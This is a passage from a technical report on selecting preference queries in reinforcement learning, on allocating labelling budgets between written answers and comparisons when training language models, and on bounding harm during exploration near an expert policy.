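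$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}H(p_i),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where p̄ is the average of the predictions. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the learner knew the right model.

This rule also picks the drop pair. It ranks the spill pair above the speed pair, even though the models disagree slightly more about the speed pair, because an answer about the spill pair can be more decisive. If the person prefers the attempt that spills, the odds that speed matters more rise from even to 38 to 1. An answer about the speed pair can only move them to 7 to 3.

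A fourth rule is to ask about behaviour close to what the current policy produces. If the arm no longer spills or drops anything, only the near-identical and speed pairs qualify. The learner avoids the drop pair but also loses the spill pair, from which it would learn more about the same question.

Comparing the drop pair gives a lot of information about the reward, but none that helps with the task, because no good policy drops the cup. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *OPRIDE* with an example in which two actions end the episode and have very uncertain rewards, while two others lead to states with high returns. Comparing the first two reduces uncertainty about the reward, but the best policy would never take either. They conclude that a learner should look for information about the best policy instead.

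One way to choose the comparisons is Top-Two Thompson Sampling, which inspired the algorithm in Agnihotri and Jain (2025), *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*. The learner draws plausible models at random until two of them recommend different behaviour, then asks for a comparison of the two recommendations. In the coffee cup example, it would ask about a fast carry and a steady one, but never about dropping the cup, because no plausible model would recommend that.

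### Pairs a person can't judge

If the learner picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, it may choose the near-identical pair, since every model gives each attempt a 50% chance of being preferred. Mu, Hu and colleagues note in *CLARIFY* that people often struggle to give a clear preference between similar clips. Under the information-gain formula, this pair scores zero because the two terms cancel, so the learner avoids it.

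The formula doesn't rule out the drop pair, though. The models make confident, opposite predictions about that pair only because no answer has covered dropped cups. If the person has no preference between tiles and rugs and answers at random, the learner will still treat the answer as 95% reliable.

In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) choose pairs that show visible movement in different directions, which people should find easy to compare. They also reward the learner for exploring rarely visited states that the answers favour. They report that SENIOR used feedback more efficiently and learned faster than five existing methods on six simulated robot-arm tasks and four real ones. Because the method changes both the questions and the exploration, the overall result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the easier questions.

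*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* instead argues against the usual practice of drawing every pair independently. Its method, LiRE, builds a ranked list of trajectories and takes the pairs from the list. A ranking of 10 trajectories implies 45 comparisons, but building it by inserting one trajectory at a time with binary search takes at most 25. The saving depends on people's preferences being consistent. One mistaken answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place and make several of the implied comparisons wrong.

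### Asking only when the answer could change the action

A learner doesn't need an answer if it would do the same thing either way. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, build an algorithm called AURORA on this idea. It is for contextual bandits, which are tasks with a single step: the learner sees a situation and chooses an action. In each round, AURORA does the following:

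1. Keep every preference function that fits the earlier answers closely enough.
2. List each action that at least one of these functions considers the best in the current situation.
3. If the list contains only one action, take it without asking.
4. Otherwise, select actions from the list and ask the expert to compare them.

If carrying the coffee slowly across a wet floor is best under every plausible reward model, the robot goes slowly and asks nothing. On a dry floor, the best speed differs between the models, so the robot asks. In the fourth step, AURORA at first selects actions at random. Once its estimated regret reaches a threshold, it favours actions that look better.

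Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

$$\text{regret}\le\min\left\{\sqrt{AT\beta},\ \frac{A^2\beta^2 d}{\Delta}\right\},\qquad \text{queries}\le\min\left\{T,\ \frac{A^3\beta^3 d^2}{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

A is the number of actions, T is the number of rounds, and Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other in any situation. The eluder dimension d measures how many new situations a learner can still mispredict after fitting the earlier ones. β grows with the variety of preference functions considered.

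With 2 actions, a margin of 0.2, d = 2 and β = 1, the limit is 800 queries, no matter how many rounds follow. Halving the margin raises the limit to 3,200. Keeping the margin at 0.2 but increasing β to 5 raises it to 100,000. All three figures assume the hidden constants are 1.

Sekhari and colleagues prove that any algorithm with expected regret of at most order √(AT) must, on some tasks, make a number of queries proportional to T. In these tasks, the best action is only slightly better than another. AURORA continues querying while either action could be best, even if choosing the wrong one would add almost no regret. Near-ties are also among the hardest comparisons for a person to judge, so a practical version might stop querying once the possible regret is small.

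For tasks with several steps, AURORAE runs a separate copy of AURORA for each step. The expert compares two actions by how well things would turn out if the expert's own policy took over afterwards. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of steps, and regret is now measured relative to the expert.

This regret can become negative, so the learner can outperform the expert. Suppose in every state, some action would earn at least 0.05 more than the expert's usual choice. Over a 20-step task, the learner's average total reward would eventually be at least 1 point higher than the expert's. DAgger can't guarantee this because it copies the expert's actions. Sekhari and colleagues' method needs only comparisons, but the expert has to imagine what would follow each action, which may be harder than comparing two finished attempts.

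After asking the expert to compare two actions, AURORAE takes one of them at random, so the expert's answer doesn't prevent a bad action in that step. AURORAE also starts without demonstrations. Demonstrations could rule out some preference functions before the first query, but the guarantees don't cover this use.

### Asking about new trials

During online training, a learner can ask about any of its past attempts, but many come from old policies that behaved quite differently from the current one. *Query-policy Misalignment In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by asking about behaviour close to the current policy and by changing which stored experience the policy trains on.

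*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoLiCER, which favours stored behaviour that the current policy is likely to produce. For example, two successive actions to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have a combined likelihood of 0.72, while two with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 have a combined likelihood of 0.02. An answer about the second sequence would provide little information about what the learner does now.

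But Heo and colleagues warn that such queries can make the guidance too local. The reward model overfits the early answers, and the learner then overestimates the value of some behaviour. To counter this, PoLiCER resets the reward model and the associated value estimates at selected points in training. The researchers report that it consistently beat existing methods on walking and robot-arm tasks.

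Work on proximal policy exploration has moved in a similar direction. In *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) concentrated queries near the current policy, though they also found that more diverse feedback helped substantially. Their later version, *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), mixes familiar and unfamiliar trajectories. It also sends the learner to rarely visited areas near its current behaviour, because the policy will probably go there next and a mistake in the reward model there would mislead it.

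BRIDGE chooses queries near the policy cloned from the demonstrations, whereas PoLiCER and proximal policy exploration choose them near the learner's current policy. Querying near the current policy lets the learner improve on the expert, but if the learner settles into mediocre behaviour, most queries will compare variations of that behaviour.

### Asking about recordings

A learner can avoid new trials altogether by asking about trajectories that already exist. OPRIDE does this with a large set of recordings that have no rewards attached. It trains two reward models on the answers so far, and for each one a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state. It then picks the two recorded clips that maximise

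$$\big|\,(V_1(\tau_1)-V_2(\tau_1))-(V_1(\tau_2)-V_2(\tau_2))\,\big|$$

Suppose the first value function gives the clips 10 and 4, and the second gives them 5 and 8. Clip one is 6 points higher under the first function and 3 points lower under the second, so the pair scores 9. If the second function instead gave the clips 5 and −1, clip one would be 6 points higher under both, and the pair would score 0. The functions would still give each clip different values, but comparing the clips wouldn't help to decide between the functions.

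Value functions help because they estimate the reward from behaving well from each state onwards, so their estimates for a state can match even when the reward models rate a bad action there differently. In the theoretical version of OPRIDE, queries also come only from policies that could still be the best. The practical version drops this restriction and searches the recordings for the pair with the highest score.

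After the last query is answered, OPRIDE also makes the learner rely less on predicted long-term gains that may come from errors in the reward model. For the 30% of data points where the value estimates vary most, it counts future reward at 70% of its value instead of 99%.

Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 10 queries per task. Each task had 1,000 recordings, of which 50 came from a noisy scripted controller. The other 950 came from a version that chose random actions 80% of the time, so these were mostly poor attempts rather than expert demonstrations. Across the 10 tasks in the main results, OPRIDE's scores averaged 67 (the paper gives 65.3, which doesn't match its task scores). The best alternative, Information Directed Reward Learning, averaged 57, and three others averaged between 25 and 31. OPRIDE had the highest score on 18 of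 the 24 Meta-World tasks in the full results. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot finds its way through mazes, its lead was smaller, at 57 to 53.

The researchers also compared selection rules while keeping the cautious discounting. The averages here are calculated from their results on seven tasks.

| Selection rule | Average | Inserting a peg | Sweeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.1 | 13.8 | 28.7 |
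| Disagreement between reward models | 56.8 | 9.7 | 18.2 |
| OPRIDE | 83.5 | 79.0 | 78.5 |

Choosing comparisons by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. OPRIDE did much better than both, though more than half of its advantage over random choice came from the peg and sweeping tasks. On the other five tasks, it led random choice by about 13 points.

Ten answers may contribute little. Yang and colleagues also trained the same kind of learner with every reward set to zero, so it learned only from the recordings. On the pushing task, it scored 57.5, close to OPRIDE's 59.1 and far above the other four preference methods, which scored between 1.8 and 30.7. A reward model fitted to ten poorly chosen answers can therefore be worse than no reward at all. The answers clearly helped on the sweeping task, where the learner scored 29.0 with zero rewards and OPRIDE scored 78.5.

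More queries helped on some tasks but not others. In a separate set of runs, the score on the pushing task rose from 50.9 with 10 queries to 76.8 with 20 and 84.0 with 100, while the score for pushing a coffee cup stayed between 55 and 60. With 10 queries, the score on the first task was 8 points lower than in the main results, so small differences between methods probably mean little.

Recorded data also limit which comparisons are available. When all the queries come from recordings, Yang and colleagues' theoretical bound has an extra error term that depends on how well the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour and doesn't shrink with more answers.

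### Asking about imagined behaviour

Pace and colleagues avoid this limit by asking a person to compare simulated trajectories. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, uses the recordings to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then finds the policies that would be best under at least one plausible reward model, picks the two whose comparison is most uncertain, and simulates a trajectory with each.

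Sim-OPRL is optimistic about rewards, in that it considers any policy that is optimal under at least one plausible reward model. It is pessimistic about the environment and avoids actions whose results can't be predicted from the recordings. Removing this pessimism in a small test environment lowered performance, because the learner used queries on trajectories that its model couldn't predict.

They compared it with an earlier method, OPRL, which selects pairs of recorded trajectories to be compared, either at random or by uncertainty. They also compared it with an algorithm that can run new trials in the true environment. The table gives the number of answers needed to reach the same 20-point target as before, averaged over six runs.

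| Task | Recorded pairs, random | Recorded pairs, most uncertain | Sim-OPRL | New trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP, a very small world | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four connected rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | target not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed between 23% and 87% fewer answers than the better of the two rules for recorded pairs. But in four of the five tasks, an algorithm that could run new trials in the environment needed even fewer, and in the sepsis simulation it needed only a third as many as Sim-OPRL. New trials let an algorithm correct its model as it learns, while Sim-OPRL's model comes only from recordings. With real patients, the extra answers would be worth collecting to avoid experimenting on them. Clinicians could also judge invented cases without seeing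 anyone's medical records.

Choosing the most uncertain recorded pair clearly beat random choice in most of these tasks, but a similar rule did not help in the OPRIDE experiments. The number of answers may be one reason. After only a few answers, two reward models may disagree mostly because they started from different random parameters, so their disagreement is a poor guide to which question would help.

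Better recordings reduce the number of answers Sim-OPRL needs. Pace and colleagues calculate that it grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2}$$

where ε is the permitted loss and ε_T is the part caused by errors in the environment model. With a permitted loss of 20 points, a model that accounts for 15 of them requires nine times as many answers as one that accounts for 5. If the model's errors use up the whole 20 points, the formula no longer promises success with any number of answers.

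Sim-OPRL generally needed fewer answers when the recorded behaviour was close to optimal, but learning from preferences became difficult when every recording came from the optimal policy and the recordings lacked variety. Such recordings contain little information about the results of other actions, so a pessimistic learner has few alternatives to simulate. A few varied or imperfect recordings may therefore help this method more than another perfect demonstration.

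ReQueST, a 2020 method by Siddharth Reddy and others, also shows a person hypothetical behaviour before the learner carries it out. The person labels the behaviour with rewards instead of comparing two attempts. ReQueST optimises imagined trajectories to be useful queries, rather than only picking from what its current policies would do, and includes some trajectories predicted to be bad. It might show the robot dropping the cup, which a method focused on the best policy would skip. This helps when dangerous states haven't yet been identified, because a person can point them out without anything being broken. The researchers tested ReQueST with simulated users on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game.

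### Answers from programs and from people

Simulated annotators are common in this field because they are fast and free. The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) sends its queries to a program called SimTeacher. The main OPRIDE results also seem to come from scripted answers, since the paper identifies a separate test as the one with real human feedback. Pace and colleagues describe no human annotators in their main experiments.

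Using a program instead of a person to answer the queries can distort a comparison of selection rules. Suppose two attempts differ by 0.1 in score, and the learner starts with even odds on which is better. If a program always picks the higher-scoring attempt, its answer provides a full bit of information. A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks that attempt only about 52% of the time, so the answer provides about 0.002 bits. A rule that favours near-ties could therefore perform very well in tests with the program but waste almost every question when a person answers.

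In the OPRIDE test with people, 15 evaluators with gaming experience each compared 50 pairs per game in five Atari games. OPRIDE scored highest in all five, with 257 in Breakout, compared with 154 for the best alternative, and 17.8 in Pong, compared with 15.3. However, the description covers only the queries that OPRIDE selected, and it is unclear whether people also answered those that the other methods would have selected. The test therefore shows that OPRIDE can learn from human answers, but it is weaker evidence that OPRIDE selects better queries.

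People also have to wait while the computer works out what to ask, as they did in the DemPref study. OPRIDE updates its reward models and value functions after every answer, and a full run with ten queries took about an hour on one graphics card, including training the final policy. Sim-OPRL collects answers in batches to update its reward models less often. Batches are more convenient for the annotator, but the learner has to choose every question in a batch before it sees any of the answers.

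## How should the labelling budget be split for language models?

For a language model, a demonstration is an answer that someone has written to a prompt, and a comparison is a judgement of which of two answers, usually model-generated, is better. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many of each to buy.

### From InstructGPT to current practice

Developers start with a base model, which is trained on a huge collection of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). They train it to imitate written answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then train it on comparisons between answers. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, made this sequence standard. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported using about 13,000 prompts with written answers. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers gives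 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts, with a reward model scoring the answers.

By 2025, published recipes had moved away from this in several ways. Many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, much as Contrastive Preference Learning does. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites Llama 3 and Tülu 3 as examples. It also cites DeepSeek's reasoning models, where reinforcement learning improved a base model's reasoning without supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so nobody has to compare two attempts. Models now write many of the answers and judgements that contractors used to supply.

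Developers of leading models usually don't disclose what they pay for human annotation, so the best public evidence on how to split a budget comes from experiments on smaller models.

### What to buy at each budget

Raghavendra and colleagues carried out more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and repeated the experiments on versions with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model for one task at a time: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions, or solving school maths problems.

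Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and at first a written answer and a comparison each counted as one example. At each budget, the researchers tested mixes with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% written answers.

| Total examples | What worked best |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Written answers only |
| Above 1,000 | Written answers first, then comparisons, with the best share of comparisons rising as the budget grows |
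| Largest budgets | Often about three comparisons for each written answer |

A good split could save a lot of data. On the three tasks other than instruction following, 5,000 examples, with 25% written answers and the rest comparisons, did about as well as 20,000 with 75% written answers. If a written answer costs twice as much as a comparison, the larger set costs 5.6 times as much as the smaller one. In mathematics, though, the best mix was only modestly better than written answers alone.

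The main experiments didn't test shares of written answers between 0 and 25%, so the best share could be below 25%. The helpfulness data also blur the distinction between the two kinds of feedback, because the researchers used the highest-rated of several responses to each prompt as the written answer.

### What happens without written answers

Using comparisons alone worked badly, which Raghavendra and colleagues call the cold-start problem. The smaller models showed little or no improvement on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly at maths.

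The DPO loss helps explain it. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model at the start of this stage. The number β controls how far the policy has to move to fit an answer. With β at 0.1, the value in these experiments, the expression in square brackets must reach 10 before the policy predicts a 73% chance of the preferred answer winning. The odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one must therefore rise about 22,000-fold. This is less drastic than it sounds, because making each token of a 100-token answer about 10% more likely is enough.

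The DPO loss depends only on the relative odds of the two answers. If the base model almost never writes out its reasoning, DPO can make one worked solution much more likely than another while both remain rare. Training first on a few written demonstrations makes worked solutions common, and the comparisons can then improve them.

In a follow-up test, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 10,000 examples that included 1,000, 100 or no written answers. Using up to 10% of the budget for written answers raised results on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually.

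One of their problems asks for the price of a pair of boots. Two pairs of heels, one costing 33 dollars and the other twice as much, together cost 5 dollars less than the boots, so the answer is 104. Here is how the model responded after different kinds of training:

| Training | Response |
|---|---|
| None | 200 dollars, with no working |
| 1,000 written answers | Correct format, but it subtracts the 5 dollars and gets 94 |
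| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered steps that repeat the same wrong statement, with no final answer |
| 1,000 written answers, then 9,000 comparisons | Correct format and the right answer, 104 |

The comparisons-only run also depended on 1,000 written solutions that its budget didn't include. The researchers had used them to train the Llama model that generated the pairs of maths solutions. A developer with no written solutions would have had to compare the base model's attempts, which were often a single word or phrase.

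### What each label costs

The best split also depends on the price of each kind of label. Raghavendra and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write maths solutions and grade attempts, and took prices for human work from earlier papers. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Labeller | One written answer | One comparison | 2,500 answers and 7,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, February 2025 | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | $14 |
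| People | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.67 | $6,275 to $7,525 |

The tested price ratios ranged from 10:1, where a written answer costs ten times as much as a comparison, to 1:5. Spending the whole budget on written answers was better only when the budget was small or written answers cost much less than comparisons. At most prices, the best plan was to buy some written answers first and spend most of the remaining money on comparisons.

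The prices for human labels are rough estimates. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a written answer costs one to two times as much as a comparison, but their figures give a range of 0.75 to 1.5 times. The price of a written answer comes from a 2021 paper about building benchmarks, and a specialist writing a long answer would charge far more. The price of a comparison is much higher than the cent or less that contractors earned for judging a short video clip in 2017, presumably because reading two answers takes longer.

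Cheap model-written labels change the split mainly by increasing the number of examples a developer can afford. About $700 buys roughly 1,000 human labels, around the point where buying only written answers stops being the best choice. The same money buys several hundred thousand labels from GPT-4o. That is far beyond the budgets in these experiments, where the trend favoured comparisons as budgets grew.

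At these prices, the cost of computing is no longer negligible. The researchers estimate that training costs about $0.00001 per example, but they also report that training on 10,000 examples takes an hour on a graphics card that rents for $1.75 an hour, or $0.000175 per example. The second figure is tiny compared with the price of a human label, but it is about 16% of the price of a GPT-4o comparison.

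A bigger concern is that the labelling model may not judge answers as people would. GPT-4o also judged the final summaries and helpful answers in these experiments, so the scores would not reveal biases that GPT-4o has but people don't.

### Why fresh answers help

Raghavendra and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training. In language-model research, "online" training can mean either that a person compares new answers during training or that a reward model fitted to old comparisons scores the new answers. Only the person's comparisons add new information about what people want, but scoring new answers with a reward model also tends to work better than DPO on fixed data.

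Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the difference by coverage. They suppose that the answers in the comparisons came from the reference policy. For DPO to be sure of finding a good policy, the reference policy must cover every answer that any policy could give:

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\le C\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and answer }y$$

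The reference policy must give every possible answer a probability of at least 1/C. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible 50-token answers, so C must be at least that large, which makes the guarantee useless.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference policy gives the first two with a probability of 50% each and never gives the third. The best policy would give the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30%. DPO could find that policy, but it could equally well end up with probabilities of 63%, 27% and 10%. The loss would be identical because the ratio of the first two probabilities is the same and the data doesn't include the third answer. If the learner generated its own answers during training, it would produce the third 10% of the time, and a KL penalty would push it back towards the reference policy.

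Song and colleagues prove that a method with this penalty needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. This requirement is weaker than DPO's, but it can still be demanding. The limit on the divergence is 2R/β, where β is now the weight of the penalty and the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. If R is 1 and β is 0.1, the limit is 20, and the best policy under the penalty could make a rare answer up to about 485 million times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

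A method called HyPO adds the penalty to DPO. It generates new answers during training to measure the KL divergence, but nobody labels or scores them. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, at 46.4% to 42.2% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 50.5% to 44.4% with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its KL divergence was also 40% and 29% lower, respectively. These are averages of only three runs, but they suggest that a developer can get more from old comparisons without paying for new ones. HyPO still did worse than full reinforcement learning with a reward model, so the penalty doesn't explain all of reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO.

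### Is judging simply easier than writing?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the coverage paper, offers a competing account. It first proves that, in an idealised setting, training through a reward model leads to the same policy as training directly on the comparisons, whatever the coverage. This setting assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scores and that training finds the exact optimum. The learner's new answers can't add information about people's preferences, because the reward model that scores them was trained on the old comparisons.

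Yet online training with a reward model helped in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model, human comparisons and DPO loss for offline and online training. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a new pair. The online version won 10 to 12 percentage points more often, and this lead stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the human data.

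They accept that coverage contributes but doubt it is the full explanation. Both methods in this experiment used the same kind of regularisation, and the gap remained. Adding a KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, narrows the gap without closing it. Some methods that don't regularise towards a reference policy also perform well.

Their explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. To judge a route through a maze, you only need to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To find the route, you need to know which way to turn in every cell. A simple rule for judging takes fewer comparisons to learn, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best under some simple rule. DPO has to learn directly how to produce answers, which is more complicated.

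If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases:

- **Two-word summaries.** Online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.
- **Word overlap with a reference summary.** The score was ROUGE-L, which counts matching words in order. To judge by this score, the reward model would effectively have to know the reference summary, and a model that knew it could simply write it out. Online training didn't help at all.

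These results fit the theory, but coverage could also explain them. Shortening answers to two tokens also shrinks the coverage problem, because there are only about 2.5 billion possible two-token answers, compared with 10²³⁵ of 50 tokens. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without the reference summaries would probably give poor scores, and the coverage account also predicts little benefit from a poor reward model. A separate test provides better evidence. In it, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries requires less capacity than writing them.

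Both accounts suggest fitting a reward model to the existing comparisons before buying more, and they help identify where new labels would be useful. In another test, the old pairs already came from the starting policy. New pairs from that same policy, labelled by the reward model, gave about the same result as DPO on the old pairs, but new pairs from the policy that DPO had already improved gave a further gain.

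### Combining old comparisons with new ones

Many developers already have a large file of comparisons and can afford some new ones. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, propose an algorithm for this situation. Their method, HPO, has almost the same name as HyPO but collects new labels during training. In each round, it does the following:

1. Generate one answer with the current policy and another with a policy based on earlier rounds.
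2. Ask a person which is better, and add the result to the online comparisons.
3. Draw γ comparisons at random from the old file.
4. Update the policy with the DPO loss on the online comparisons and the γ old ones, plus a term that discourages answers like those the earlier policies gave.

The extra term makes the policy explore unfamiliar answers, which DPO alone does not encourage. The old comparisons reduce the need for exploration where people's preferences are already clear.

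The analysis assumes that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the best policy is among the candidates, and that no candidate differs too much from the reference policy in the probability it gives to any answer. It doesn't assume that the old comparisons include the best policy's answers. After T new comparisons, the best policy found so far falls short of the optimum by at most of the order of

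$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{(1+\gamma/T)\,S}{T}}$$

leaving out logarithms. R is the largest total reward, V limits how far the candidates may differ from the reference, and S measures how often the learner can still meet pairs of answers that it misjudges. Good old comparisons make S smaller.

When the score is a weighted sum of d known features, S is roughly the number of feature combinations that the old comparisons leave almost untested. If there are 100 features and the old comparisons leave 25 combinations almost untested, the square of the shortfall scales with 100 × 25 instead of 100 × 100, so HPO needs a quarter as many new comparisons for the same shortfall. Bose and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, methods using only old or only new comparisons can't do better than the 100 × 100 scaling.

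The improvement is in how the bound scales with the number of features, but the constants are very large. When R is 3, the leading factor in the bound for weighted sums is about 1,200, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of that factor, about 1.5 million. The bounds for the other methods don't include this factor.

The bound also doesn't depend on how many comparisons the old file contains. Taken literally, it implies that drawing 10,000 times from 100 old comparisons would help as much as drawing from 10,000 different ones with the same average coverage, although repeating a noisy answer adds no information. The result is therefore more plausible when the file contains at least γ comparisons.

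On an artificial problem with 500 possible answers, 100 features and simulated preferences, HPO started with 500 old comparisons and found better policies than purely online and purely offline methods did with the same total number of comparisons. The researchers haven't tested it on a language model, so how many labels it would save there is unknown.

### Choosing which answers to compare

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) measured labelling savings on actual language-model answers. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and an algorithm picked two to compare. The usual approach is to pick the two at random. The best alternative was double Thompson sampling, which uses ten reward models trained on the same feedback to choose pairs much as Top-Two Thompson Sampling did in the coffee example.

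Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 random comparisons with about a tenth as many. Choosing the pair on which the ten models disagreed most worked very well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that this method kept selecting answers that earlier feedback had shown to be poor.

The labels came from a reward model that the researchers had based on the larger Gemini Pro and fitted to human comparisons. It agreed with people on about 75% of unseen pairs. The researchers sampled its choices from the Bradley-Terry model, so it gave the same label twice for the same pair only about 62% of the time. This is more realistic than always picking the higher-scoring answer. However, the same reward model was also used to measure the final win rates, so the experiment shows how quickly a learner can match this simulated rater rather than human raters.

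Gemini Nano also never changed. At the end, each learner used its reward model to pick the best of 100 new answers. Each learner also kept only its latest 3,200 labels for further training. A method that uses 30,000 labels may lose more from this limit than one that uses 3,000, so the tenfold reduction in labels could be smaller if both methods kept all their data.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) extends Thompson sampling to a model that keeps training as feedback arrives. Its algorithm combines a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty with a search guided by the current policy. The researchers describe their experiments as the first fully online test of active exploration for language models.

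At 67 cents per human comparison, reducing 30,000 comparisons to 3,000 would save about 18,000 dollars. With GPT-4o's labels, it would save about 30 dollars. But choosing from 100 candidates for each of 3,000 prompts requires generating 300,000 answers, compared with 60,000 for 30,000 random pairs. Active exploration is therefore most useful when people supply the labels. With cheap model-written labels, it could cost more than it saves.

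### Where the analogy with control fails

In BRIDGE's experiments, the cloned policy learned the task entirely from 2 to 30 demonstrations. A base model can already write and can often solve the problem, so the 1,000 written maths solutions mainly taught it to show its working in the required format. A written answer may therefore replace a different number of comparisons than a robot demonstration does.

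The answers also don't have to come from an optimal expert. In the maths experiment, GPT-4o wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept those with the correct final answer. In HPO, comparisons between mediocre answers are useful as long as they test different features. BRIDGE's guarantee, by contrast, requires an optimal expert.

The dynamics are also much simpler for language models. Each new token is added to the end of the text, so there are no unknown dynamics to estimate, and the part of BRIDGE's regret bound that covers them has no counterpart. A bad draft wastes only computing time if nobody acts on it. These differences shrink when a model uses software tools or holds a long conversation, because what happens next depends on more than the text it writes. Swamy and colleagues predict that online training will have a greater advantage on such tasks, which require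 more planning, but their experiments covered only summaries.

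## Does staying near an expert make exploration safe?

A robot can do damage while it is learning, and Macuglia and colleagues present BRIDGE partly as a solution to this. They say restricting the learner to policies near the clone keeps it out of unsafe regions, and they call the confidence set a safe set.

Two separate arguments support staying close to the expert. First, an unfamiliar policy may break something before anyone has judged it. Second, a reward model trained on comparisons of familiar behaviour may wrongly give unfamiliar behaviour a high score, and a learner that maximises the score will then shift towards the behaviour that the model overrates.

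More comparisons can correct a reward model, as they did in the Atari experiments, but they can't prevent damage from a bad trial, because the person judges the attempt after the robot has made it. A physical robot faces both reward model errors and damage from trials, while only reward model errors matter in a simulator or when a language model drafts text that nobody acts on.

### How much harm a small distance allows

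Suppose the expert never causes a certain harm, such as hitting a person, and a policy at Hellinger distance h from the expert causes it in a fraction q of episodes. Sort all trajectories into two groups, harmful and harmless. The expert's probabilities for the groups are 0 and 1, and the policy's are q and 1 − q. Grouping trajectories can only make two policies look more alike, so

$$1-h^2\;\le\;\sqrt{0\cdot q}+\sqrt{1\cdot(1-q)}=\sqrt{1-q}$$

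Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the limit on harm:

$$q\;\le\;1-(1-h^2)^2$$

BRIDGE measures distance from the clone because it doesn't have the expert's policy. If the radius is 0.1 and the expert is in the set, a policy on the opposite side of the set can be up to 0.2 from the expert and could cause harm in up to 7.8% of episodes.

| Radius around the clone | Largest distance from the expert | Harmful episodes, at most | If all the policies are deterministic |
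|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.8% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 29% | 8% |

The limits are lower for deterministic policies because the squared distance is then the probability that two policies disagree during an episode. With a radius of 0.1, the policy and the expert each disagree with the clone in at most 1% of episodes, so they disagree with each other in at most 2%.

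Each comparison uses two attempts, so over 200 comparisons, a radius of 0.1 allows an average of up to 31 harmful attempts, or 8 if the policies are deterministic. That may be acceptable if the harm is a scratched table but not if it is an injured person, and the distance doesn't measure how severe the harm is.

These are worst cases, and most policies in the set may be harmless. However, BRIDGE's selection rule favours policies that visit states with little data, where accidents seem more likely.

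### Why rare disasters need so many demonstrations

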